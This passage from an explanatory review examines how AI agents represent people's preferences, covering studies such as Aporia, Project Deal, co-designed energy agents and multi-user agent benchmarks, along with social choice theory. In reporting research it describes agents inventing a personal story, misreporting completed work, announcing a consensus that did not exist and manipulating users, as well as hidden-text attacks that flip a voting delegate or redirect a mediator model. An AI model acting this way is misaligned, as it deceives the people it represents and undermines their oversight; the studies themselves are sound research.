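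Hedwig could also misread habitual approval as a preference for fewer check-ins, which it infers when a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions. A developer with Claude Code's average approval rate of 97% would meet that threshold even if they had stopped reading the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help, but Shukla and colleagues didn't test whether it can detect inattentive approvals. Hard constraints avoid this problem because repeated quick approvals can't remove them.

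### Bringing hidden decisions to the developer

Hedwig tries to reduce the number of times an agent asks. Aporia, another prototype, asks about decisions that an agent would normally make without telling anyone. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, describe how it works:

1. The developer types a goal, such as controlling who can see each paper in a system for managing conference submissions.
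2. One agent reads the code and writes yes/no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The developer sees five at a time, with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.
3. The developer answers, adds a comment if necessary or dismisses the question. Aporia stores each answer in a *Decision Bank*, where the developer can edit it or add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about.
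4. A second agent writes a set of tests for each decision.
5. When the developer is satisfied, a third agent writes the code and runs the tests.

Kasibatla and colleagues had eight students and six professional engineers add features to the conference system. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same language model. Participants then described from memory what their software did, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code.

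When participants used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. One participant, for example, wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the software let them open the papers. Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, though this is partly because it asked so many questions. The researchers also had to judge what counted as a decision in the Claude Code conversations. Ratings of mental effort and frustration didn't differ significantly.

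Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered. With Claude Code, seven began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it in the survey afterwards. One of them admitted to approving the plan without enough care.

Another participant would normally have said no to a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after Aporia showed them that the existing code already had one. A principal model trained on this person's past choices might well have predicted "no", which would have matched their usual preference but not the answer they gave once they knew about the existing limit.

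But yes/no questions are easy to answer without thinking. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and four found some irrelevant. If Aporia's stored answers were later used to train a principal model, those clicks would look the same as considered decisions. The study covered single sessions, so it doesn't show whether answers from one project would help with the next.

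The participants liked the Decision Bank more than the tests, and most of them didn't always read the tests. Aporia handles only decisions that a test can check. For the clinic, a test could confirm that the software deletes accounts after seven years, but not that the records officer had agreed to that period.

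## Pilots and surveys: whether people notice when an agent represents them badly

Some participants in the Aporia study began to doubt their design only when they were asked to describe it in a survey. People whose agents answer for them may never be asked. They see a finished plan or a purchase, but usually not the answers behind it or what a better agent would have achieved. Two recent trials compared how well agents represented people with what those people thought of the agents.

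### A market in which agents did the trading

In December 2025, AI agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each employee first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

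Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants learned about the different models, and which market was real, only after answering a survey. In the real market, which was one of the all-Opus ones, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

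The choice of model made a clear difference:

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

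The median item sold for $12, so two or three dollars is a sizeable share of the price. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The average participant in the real market made between five and six deals, so two more deals is also a large difference.

Average fairness ratings were nearly the same for deals by Opus agents (4.05) and Haiku agents (4.06), on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. But these averages may mask unfair deals, because each end of the scale stood for unfairness to a different party. If one end meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, an agent that got bad deals both when buying and when selling could still average close to 4.

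The rankings are more informative. The survey showed participants what they had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But with 28 people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so it's possible that many of them did notice. Some of the 11 may also have had good reasons for their ranking, since getting a book they wanted could matter more to them than overpaying by $2.

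Outside an experiment, people would have less to go on, because nobody would show them what another agent had obtained. Their instructions didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Otherwise, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. (Anthropic notes that another negotiation experiment found that prompts do matter.)

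One agent bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned. It had predicted his taste correctly, but it hadn't asked whether he already had one. In a discussion about spending a day with a colleague's dog, another agent made up a story about having just moved house. The employee could see at once that he had a duplicate snowboard, but sellers can't tell from a completed sale that their agent accepted $3 too little.

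All 69 participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents and designed, ran and reported the study. They traded with colleagues using money the company had given them, and only 52 finished the survey. People might look more closely at a deal worth $4,000, but sellers would also have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

### Agents that people helped to design

Longer involvement might help people judge an agent better. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build agents to represent their preferences about home energy use. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality and household. In an online interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three hypothetical questions and then saw their agent's answers. If an answer was badly wrong, the software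 revised the description and the agent tried again.

In a later survey, participants answered questions about five new scenarios, and their agents answered the same questions separately. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed in the survey that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They hadn't seen the agents' new answers, which ranged from almost complete disagreement with the person to agreement on every proposal.

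Some of the errors followed a pattern. Unlike the people they represented, the agents never chose the neutral option, and they expressed strong views more often. One proposal was to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents mostly mentioned benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents had no personal information to use.

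The agents did best on questions where most people agreed with each other. As in the stroke study, answering such questions well takes little knowledge of the individual. Nobody could see this pattern from their own agent's answers alone, because finding it requires comparing many people with their agents.

Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". The interview tested the agent on only a few questions and let it try again after bad answers, so most people had seen good answers by the end. They may also have taken general statements as personal, or liked the agent more because they had helped to make it. Sometimes they changed their own view to fit the agent's answer. One participant wanted cheaper energy for poorer households to depend on the time of day, to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households can't easily change when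 they use energy, and the participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

The study can't establish that taking part caused the trust, because everyone took part and no comparison group received an equally accurate agent ready-made. Fell rightly avoids drawing statistical conclusions from 12 participants. The later survey answers are also an imperfect standard for judging the agents, since few people have settled views on energy pricing. One person opposed special tariffs for poorer households in the interview but was neutral about a similar proposal in the survey, while the agent's answer matched the earlier view. The study does show that people can strongly approve of an agent whose predictions are uneven.

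### A voting delegate and a workplace twin

People can do better if they try to break their own agent. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on how companies should be run. He then asked it about a real shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given.

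Hall then added misleading claims about who supported the proposal to its text, in a way a human reader wouldn't notice. The delegate now recommended voting yes. Hall took about ten minutes to find a way to reverse the recommendation, and he decided not to let the delegate vote unsupervised again.

This is one person's account of one proposal, and a delegate that guessed would have matched him half the time. Hall also discloses consulting income from Meta and the investment firm a16z crypto. But the case shows a risk that an ordinary match rate can miss, which is that a delegate may be accurate on honestly written questions and still fail when a question's author wants a particular answer. Hall knew the second recommendation was wrong only because he had already formed a view, which a shareholder who delegates to avoid reading proposals wouldn't have.

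In a workplace, the person represented may not see the agent's answers. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes an agent that replies for employees in meetings, chats and emails, using documents and channels the employee can access. The agent labels its messages as coming from an agent and can flag gaps in its knowledge for the employee to fill. Microsoft says the agent handled 158 questions in one hour-long session and that it answers around 90% of questions satisfactorily.

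These are Microsoft's own figures, and the company doesn't explain who judged the answers or how. At 90%, about 16 of the 158 answers would have been unsatisfactory. The main examples are questions about products and projects, which can often be answered from documents, so the figure is weak evidence of how well DigitalMe predicts an employee's preferences. Microsoft plans to add memory and information about individual working styles. This would bring DigitalMe closer to a principal model and make its errors harder for colleagues to recognise, because a colleague can look up a date but would have to ask the employee whether they really prefer a later launch.

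### What people say they would delegate

In June 2026, YouGov asked a representative sample of 1,126 American adults what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. The most accepted tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling calls and messages, including replying to them. For each, 28% would definitely or probably allow it. A majority (55%) definitely wouldn't let AI represent them in a legal dispute. Among people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate a purchase, compared with 8% of those who never use them. This may be because using AI makes people more willing to delegate to it, or because people who are already willing use it more.

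A CBS News poll of 2,500 American adults in March 2026 found a similar division between tasks. People were comfortable having AI proofread and search online, but less comfortable having it do their taxes or handle their finances.

Many people want something between full control and full delegation. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten of more than a thousand participants around the world preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. In discussions described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States were cautious about complex medical and financial tasks, but more open to letting agents act if users had safeguards such as final approval.

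In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI to judge nine tasks each, from a set of 45. Respondents were more willing to automate travel and communication than tasks involving health or their profession. They were less willing when they expected to lose some of the fulfilment of doing a task themselves. In written answers, many wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final decision. The sample wasn't representative, but respondents' answers resemble those of the developers who kept some tasks because they wanted to do the thinking.

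Survey results depend heavily on the wording. In an Accenture survey of 4,048 American shoppers, 58% said they would let an agent complete tasks for them, 22% would let it decide what to buy and 8% would let it make purchases independently (ConsumerAffairs, *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*). But in a survey for Croud, a marketing agency, 69% said they would let AI buy something without their approving the transaction (ConsumerAffairs, *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*). Both results could be accurate, because someone might let an agent reorder soap but not choose Christmas presents.

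### What approval and satisfaction can establish

Many of these people want final approval over the agent's answers, but this protects them only if they can recognise a wrong answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by asking 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised features of the response they had rejected.

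The texts were unfamiliar and the choice had no consequences. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of such swaps. An engineer would probably object if a plan reversed a view they had argued for in meetings. They might well accept "seven years" in a plan after answering "two" in a hurry, and even more easily if they had never considered the question.

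In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), manipulative agents moved people away from the best option and towards harmful ones, yet participants rated these agents much like neutral ones for soundness, informativeness and personalisation. Ellis and Huang found with lotteries that people also misjudge which agent predicts them better.

People can't rely on an agent's own account of its actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' complaints about agents, and 679 of them (about 10%) involve an agent misreporting what it had done. In one, the agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. These complaints include only the false reports that someone caught.

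Satisfaction ratings are more useful for comparing procedures that people have tried. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways of helping to divide an AI safety budget: joining a discussion, sending an agent to it, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. People were less satisfied with the single model than with taking part, and sending an agent closed 68% of that gap. It closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

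These ratings are good evidence of how people want a decision made, and they could also show that an agent is rude or tiresome, but they can't show how well each agent argued. In separate simulations, Anthis and colleagues found that the final budget was closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person's agent used certain models, wrote longer messages or was less cooperative. A real person who saw only the budget couldn't tell how much influence a different agent would have had.

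### Holding back questions as a check

A better check is to hold back some questions that the model would otherwise answer, ask the person, and compare. Fell's second survey did this on a small scale. For the clinic, it could work as follows:

1. The agent randomly picks one in ten of the questions it is about to answer from the principal model.
2. The model records its prediction where the engineer can't see it.
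3. The agent asks the engineer the question without recommending an answer. "I have no view" is an acceptable reply.
4. Software compares the two answers and keeps a separate score for each type of question.
5. The agent then reveals the prediction and asks whether the engineer wants to change their answer.

Random selection matters because asking only the questions the agent was unsure about would never reveal the mistakes it makes confidently. The prediction is hidden because Fell's participants sometimes adopted their agent's view. The last step measures that effect separately, so that a persuasive model isn't mistaken for an accurate one. A generic model should answer the same questions for comparison. The agent should also ask the engineer a few of the questions again weeks later to measure how often the engineer's own answers change.

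The engineer should answer actual questions instead of just approving a description of their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with emails, but urgency didn't predict when they wanted it. An engineer could likewise approve the description "cautious about deleting data" and then choose a two-year retention period.

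If an interruption costs $5, checking one question in ten adds an average of 50 cents per question. But a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the model matches the engineer on 45 of 50 held-back questions, the match rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. If the true rate is 79%, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than about $24. If it is 96%, that threshold rises to $125.

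The check works best for frequent questions where a mistake costs little. Eleven matches in a row would establish, with 95% confidence, the 75% reliability that a $20 mistake requires. A $400 mistake requires 98.75% reliability, which would take about 240 matches in a row to establish. At $5 per question, that would cost $1,200. Few engineers will ever answer 240 questions about retention periods, so for rare and costly decisions it is simpler to ask the person every time.

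A random sample of ordinary questions probably won't include one written to mislead the model. Hall suggests a tool that warns users when a small change in wording reverses a recommendation. This tool could run without taking up the engineer's time. Neither the sample nor the tool would reveal a question that the agent failed to ask.

Holding back questions also doesn't work well for a negotiation. The owner of the folding bike could have said in advance what price they would accept, but not what price a good agent would get, because that depended on the buyer's agent. Anthropic could measure the $27 difference only because it had run the same market with another model.

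## Several people who must agree: what the theory says

At the clinic, the engineer, the records officer and the head must all accept the same retention period. Suppose the engineer wants two years, the head four and the officer seven. An agent with a principal model of each person would still have four different things to do:

- *Predict* what each person thinks.
- *Combine* the three views into one answer, for example by majority vote.
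- *Find a proposal* that all three can accept.
- *Obtain consent* from each of them.

Better models improve the predictions. They also help the agent find a proposal, because without taking up anyone's time it can discard any option that one of the three would reject. To do this, a model has to predict which options a person would accept, not just their favourite. A model that predicts only that the engineer would answer "two" doesn't show whether the engineer would accept four.

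A better model of a person doesn't give an agent that person's consent, as agency law already implies when only one person is involved. Likewise, neither the engineer nor the head can give permission for the officer. The three could agree in advance to accept whatever a vote or an agent decides, but each would have to consent to that arrangement.

### How prediction errors combine

If a model predicts each person's view with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, all three of its predictions about the clinic's staff will be right 73% of the time (0.9³). For a group of five, that falls to 59% (0.9⁵).

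A predicted vote can still come out right when some of the predictions behind it are wrong. Suppose five people vote yes or no, and the model predicts each vote with 75% accuracy:

| How the five people would really vote | Chance that the model predicts the right result |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 90% |
| 4 to 1 | 79% |
| 3 to 2 | 62% |

When all five people agree, the model gets the result wrong only if it is wrong about at least three of them. In a three-to-two vote, one wrong prediction about someone in the majority is enough, unless a wrong prediction about someone in the minority cancels it out. With 101 people, the model is practically certain to get the result right when everyone agrees, but only about 52% likely to when the vote is 51 to 50.

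Consultation matters most in close votes, because one person changing their mind could change the result. Those are also the votes that the model predicts worst. When the model predicts a three-to-two split, the agent should therefore ask people before it announces a winner.

The errors probably won't be independent, since one language model is likely to make all five predictions. Suppose it predicts "yes" too often, getting 95% of yes voters right but only 55% of no voters. Its accuracy is still 75% if the two views are equally common. But it predicts the group's result correctly 95% of the time when three of the five would vote yes, and only 21% of the time when three would vote no. Peng and colleagues found biases of this kind in digital twins.

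Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority of jurors is more reliable than any single juror if each is more likely to be right than wrong and they err independently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that jurors who all copy a few opinion leaders are no more reliable than a small number of independent ones. Five copies of one language model would have the same problem.

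The clinic needs everyone's agreement, so missing one objection is worse than miscounting one vote would be under majority rule. Suppose half of all proposals suit all three people and the other half have exactly one objector. If the model predicts each person's answer with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, one in ten of the proposals it predicts everyone will accept will have an objector. It will also wrongly discard about 27% of the proposals that suit everyone.

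Some errors in predicting a person's answer don't change the group's decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one that leads, on average, to an equivalent outcome for the group, even if it doesn't copy the person's every word. Suppose the clinic adopts the middle of the three periods. If the model predicts ten years for the officer instead of seven, the clinic still adopts four, but if it predicts six years for the head instead of four, the clinic adopts six. Accuracy about the person in the middle therefore matters most, although the officer may reasonably object to a representative that asks for ten.

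### When perfect knowledge gives no group answer

Taking the middle value works because the periods can be ordered from shortest to longest, and each person likes a period less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with such preferences and an odd number of people, the middle person's favourite beats or ties with every other option in a majority vote. Here, the head and the officer prefer four years to two, and the engineer and the head prefer four to seven, so four years wins both votes.

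But a retention policy also covers who may open the records. Suppose the clinic can delete records after two years (Delete), keep them for seven years in a locked archive (Archive), or keep them for seven years where any doctor can read them (Open).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Delete | Archive | Open |
| Records officer | Archive | Open | Delete |
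| Head | Open | Delete | Archive |

All three rankings are reasonable. The engineer wants as little data exposed as possible, and the officer wants complete records, preferably secure ones. The head wants doctors to use the records and sees no point in paying to store records they can't open.

Delete beats Archive by two votes to one, Archive beats Open, and Open beats Delete. Whichever option the clinic picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. This is *Condorcet's paradox*, and it would occur even with perfect models of what all three people want.

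The agent could hold two votes in a row, but then their order determines the outcome. If it starts with Delete against Archive, Open wins the second vote. If it starts with Archive against Open, Delete wins, and if it starts with Open against Delete, Archive wins. An agent that chooses the order can therefore choose the policy, even if it reports every vote correctly.

With three people and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings, about 6%, produce a cycle. The share rises with more people and more options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cycles can be much rarer when some rankings are more common than others.

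The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He looked for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
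- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five when there are at least two people and three or more options.

Arrow wanted a method that someone could choose before learning what people prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the theorem doesn't limit an approach that deals with a single known set of rankings. An agent with perfect models of the people involved would have such a set, but it would still need a reason to choose one of the clinic's three options. The rankings can't provide one, since each option comes first, second and third exactly once. If the models could be wrong, the agent also needs a method that works for the other rankings people might have.

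Another way out is to measure how strongly people feel. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense, but many later theorists allow it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the goal of an agent that serves several people as a weighted sum, which for the clinic would be

*w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃*

Each *U* measures how well an action serves one person, and each *w* is the priority that person gets. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted total among those that rules on authority and privacy allow. A principal model could help estimate *U*, but Yang and colleagues have someone outside the system set the weights. Data about the engineer can't determine how much the engineer's wishes should count against the head's.

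### Why people may mislead an agent

When several people share a decision, each may do better by hiding what they want. Suppose each person at the clinic names one option, the most popular option wins, and the agent draws lots if there is a tie. The engineer values Delete at 0.6, Archive at 0.4 and Open at 0. If all three are honest, each option gets one vote, and the draw is worth 0.33 to the engineer on average. If the engineer names Archive instead, Archive wins by two votes to one, which is worth 0.4 to the engineer.

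Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that under any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by submitting a false ranking, unless one person dictates the result. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible ranking and always pick one winner without using chance. Gibbard later proved a similar result for rules that use chance.

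If a private agent bargains for the engineer alone, the engineer can tell it the truth and leave the exaggeration to the agent. But if the agent reports honestly to the group, or serves all three people, the engineer has a reason to mislead it. A principal model that learns from the engineer's statements would then learn the exaggeration too.

AI weakens the usual reason for not worrying about strategic lies, which is that people rarely know enough about each other's preferences, or calculate well enough, to find a lie that benefits them. Someone with good AI models of their colleagues has much of the information, and an agent can do the calculation.

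*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game, in which a robot learns what one human wants, to several people. The robot tries to maximise a combined measure of everyone's rewards, such as their sum, while each person cares only about their own. Because the people no longer share the robot's goal, they may not benefit from teaching it accurately. In one simulation, a robot learned from the routes that two people took through a small grid. Honesty was best for one person when the other's preferences overlapped with theirs, but a misleading route worked better when there was no overlap.

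A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that when a robot tries to match people's average behaviour, a computer can quickly find a good misleading route for someone to demonstrate. The person multiplies the result they want by the number of people, subtracts what the others demonstrate, and demonstrates something as close to the answer as possible. If the clinic's agent averaged the three retention periods, it would choose about 4.3 years. The officer, who wants seven, should therefore claim to want 3 × 7 − (2 + 4) = 15 years, which makes the average exactly seven. If the agent takes the middle value instead, claiming 15 years gains the officer nothing, so the choice of rule can remove the incentive to exaggerate when preferences are single-peaked.

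Fickinger and colleagues' own remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person. Each person then maximises

*β × (value of their own choice to them) + (value of what the robot does)*

where *β* sets how much the direct consequences matter. Suppose the engineer has to run a separate system under whichever option they name, and *β* is 1. Naming Delete is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93, while naming Archive is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the engineer does better by being honest. In votes like this one, with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that can make a false vote worthwhile falls from a third when *β* is 0 to a ninth when it is 1.

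This is a reason for a principal model to give more weight to choices the engineer had to live with than to statements made to influence the policy. The engineer's old code is useful partly because the engineer didn't write it to win this argument, whereas telling an agent "two years" has hardly any direct consequences for the engineer.

People can also hide how much a deal is worth to them. Suppose the officer's department could pay the engineer's to keep the records for five extra years. Only the officer knows what this is worth, only the engineer knows what it would cost, and each figure is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in cases like this, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every deal that would benefit both sides, unless an outsider subsidises it. Some of these deals fail because the officer gains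 by understating the value and the engineer gains by overstating the cost. With these figures, even the best procedure misses deals where the two sides' combined gain would be less than $250. Accurate models of both sides would remove the obstacle, but the officer is unlikely to want the engineer's agent to know the highest price the officer would pay.

### What a wider search can do

People usually compare a handful of options. An agent with three principal models could compare thousands overnight, including some that nobody at the clinic has thought of. It might propose that the clinic let any doctor read a record for the first two years, then move it to an archive that doctors can open if they give a reason, and delete it after seven years. If all three people prefer this proposal to each of the original options, the cycle among those options no longer matters.

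There is some evidence that language models are good at finding common ground. Jarrett and colleagues used a model that earlier researchers had trained to write statements a group could agree on. People preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

The search does need detailed models of each person's preferences. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but a robot that observes only each person's favourite would never learn this.

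A wider search also gives the models more chances to be wrong. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 proposals, of which 100 suit everyone and the rest have exactly one objector. With 90% accuracy and independent errors, the models approve about 73 of the good proposals and 802 of the others, so about 92% of the approved proposals would still meet an objection. The agent can use the search to draw up a shortlist, but it has to show that list to the people.

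Computing power may also help prevent false reports. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* proposes having a computer design a decision rule for each case. This may get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. If the agent could use principal models to rule out most of those preferences, it might find a rule under which nobody in this group gains by lying. But people would then have a reason to influence which preferences are ruled out.

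No search will find an agreement if the engineer will accept at most two years, the officer will accept no less than seven, and neither cares about anything else. One of them then has to give way, or someone with authority over both has to decide.

### When discussion changes people's minds

The clinic's three people might also resolve their cycle by talking. Suppose the officer explains that former patients sometimes ask for their records after five years. The head still prefers Open, but now ranks Archive above Delete. Archive then beats Delete because the officer and the head prefer it, and it beats Open because the engineer and the officer prefer it.

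A perfect model of the head's earlier views is now wrong about the comparison that settled the matter. An agent that skipped the meeting because it already knew everyone's preferences would still face the cycle.

Some political theorists think discussion often leads people to agree on what a choice is about, such as how much data to expose, even if they still disagree about how much is acceptable. Their preferences then become single-peaked, and majority voting has a winner. Surveys of people before and after organised discussions fit this idea, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says researchers need more evidence.

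To predict how the head would respond to the officer's argument, a model would first have to predict that the officer would make it, which depends on what the officer knows and on what the engineer has just said. Jarrett and colleagues warn that small errors can compound when representatives interact over several rounds. In their procedure, people write opinions, a model drafts a joint statement, people criticise it, and the model revises it. If a representative gets its person's opinion wrong in the first round, the draft changes, and the representative then criticises a text that the person would never have seen. After a real discussion, the agent should ask people again and update its models of them from the new answers.

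Discussion can also expose an agreement that rests on a misunderstanding. The encyclopedia gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. At the clinic, the engineer and the officer might both accept Archive, each believing that the other's department will pay for the storage. Accurate models would predict "yes" from both, but the agreement would fail when the first bill arrived.

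## Several people who must agree: experiments and trials

The clinic's engineer, records officer and head could share one agent, or each could send their own. A shared agent hears all three sides, so it needs rules for whose wishes come first and what it may pass on from one person to another. Separate agents each serve one person, but they have to reach an agreement, and their owners may never look at it. Researchers have tried both arrangements, but in many of the trials a model judged the result, so it's unclear whether the people would have accepted it.

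### One agent for everybody

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as the shared agent of an imaginary company. In the first of three tests, several employees send instructions that may conflict. For example, the chief executive tells the agent to halt work on a new AI model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Each employee has an authority level from 1 to 10. The agent must list the requests it accepts, putting higher authority and the company's interests first, then carry them out.

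The score for the list is

*F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) ÷ (all requests accepted + all valid requests)*

If three requests are valid and the agent accepts those three plus one it should have refused, it scores 6/7, or about 86%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1%. Badly formatted answers counted as zero, which may explain some of the low scores.

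Agents also carried out requests less accurately when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the employees' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they weren't. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. One likely reason is that developers train chat models to serve a single user. The interfaces in the test had no way to mark several users as separate people, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into one block of text with labels.

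In the second test, the agent guards confidential information, such as salaries, while some employees falsely claim to have permission to see it. In the third, it schedules a meeting by asking people when they are free.

| Model | Privacy score | Helpfulness to authorised people | Meetings scheduled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4% |
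| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost no information, but it withheld a lot from people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

Scheduling is closest to the clinic's problem because everyone must be able to accept the result. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when people stated all their constraints at the start and 75.0% when they revealed only some. An older model, Llama 3 70B, once announced a consensus after a participant had said the time didn't work. Success was also less likely in larger groups.

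A language model played the employees in the last two tests, and people's only role was to rate a sample of cases, mainly for realism. The first test fixes in advance who wins a conflict, so it measures whether an agent obeys a known hierarchy. The clinic has no such hierarchy for retention, since all three people must agree. Yang and colleagues warn against treating seniority as authority in real use, and want authority to come from explicit rules that people can inspect and contest.

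### A mediator whose work people judged

A shared agent can also look for common ground instead of ranking people's requests. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Each member of a small group in the United Kingdom privately wrote an opinion on a divisive question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. The machine drafted a group statement, each member criticised it, and the machine wrote a revised version.

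People preferred this model's statements to those of human mediators. That preference is evidence that they agreed, because they read and judged the text themselves, but it is weaker than consent to a policy, because nobody had to live with the result. At the clinic, all three people might endorse the statement "we should keep records only as long as patients need them" and still disagree about how many years that is.

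Jarrett and colleagues, who used the machine in their own experiments, observed that it tends to disregard a criticism that differs from the rest. This is another weakness when everyone in a group must agree. If the engineer and the head accept four years and only the officer objects, the officer's criticism matters most.

Participants might also word their opinions to manipulate the machine. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated attacks using text addressed to the model and meant to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the group's statement. How well the attacks worked depended on their rhetoric and on how the group's opinions were divided.

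### Replacing a participant with a model

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write opinions and criticisms. Jarrett and colleagues tested whether a model could write the criticisms for them.

Since they judge a representative by the group's outcome, not by its exact words, they compare what people get from that outcome:

*gap = largest difference between expected payoffs with the real people and with the representatives*

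The gap is the largest difference across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes that the representative might face. A gap of zero means that using the representatives does not change anyone's expected payoff.

The data came from 2,290 people who took part in 1,662 discussions with the machine. The researchers trained two models on the criticisms that 1,828 of these people wrote, and tested them on the other 462. For each test case, the model received the question, the person's opinion and the draft statement, and wrote a criticism in that person's place. The machine then used this criticism to revise the statement.

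When untrained models wrote the criticisms, estimated payoffs fell significantly, whether the models replaced one participant or the whole group. With trained models, the payoffs fell little or not at all. A separate model also compared the new statements with the originals. Its comparisons showed little difference between good and bad representatives when only one person was replaced, probably because the machine ignores unusual criticisms. When everyone was replaced, the larger trained model did notably better than the others.

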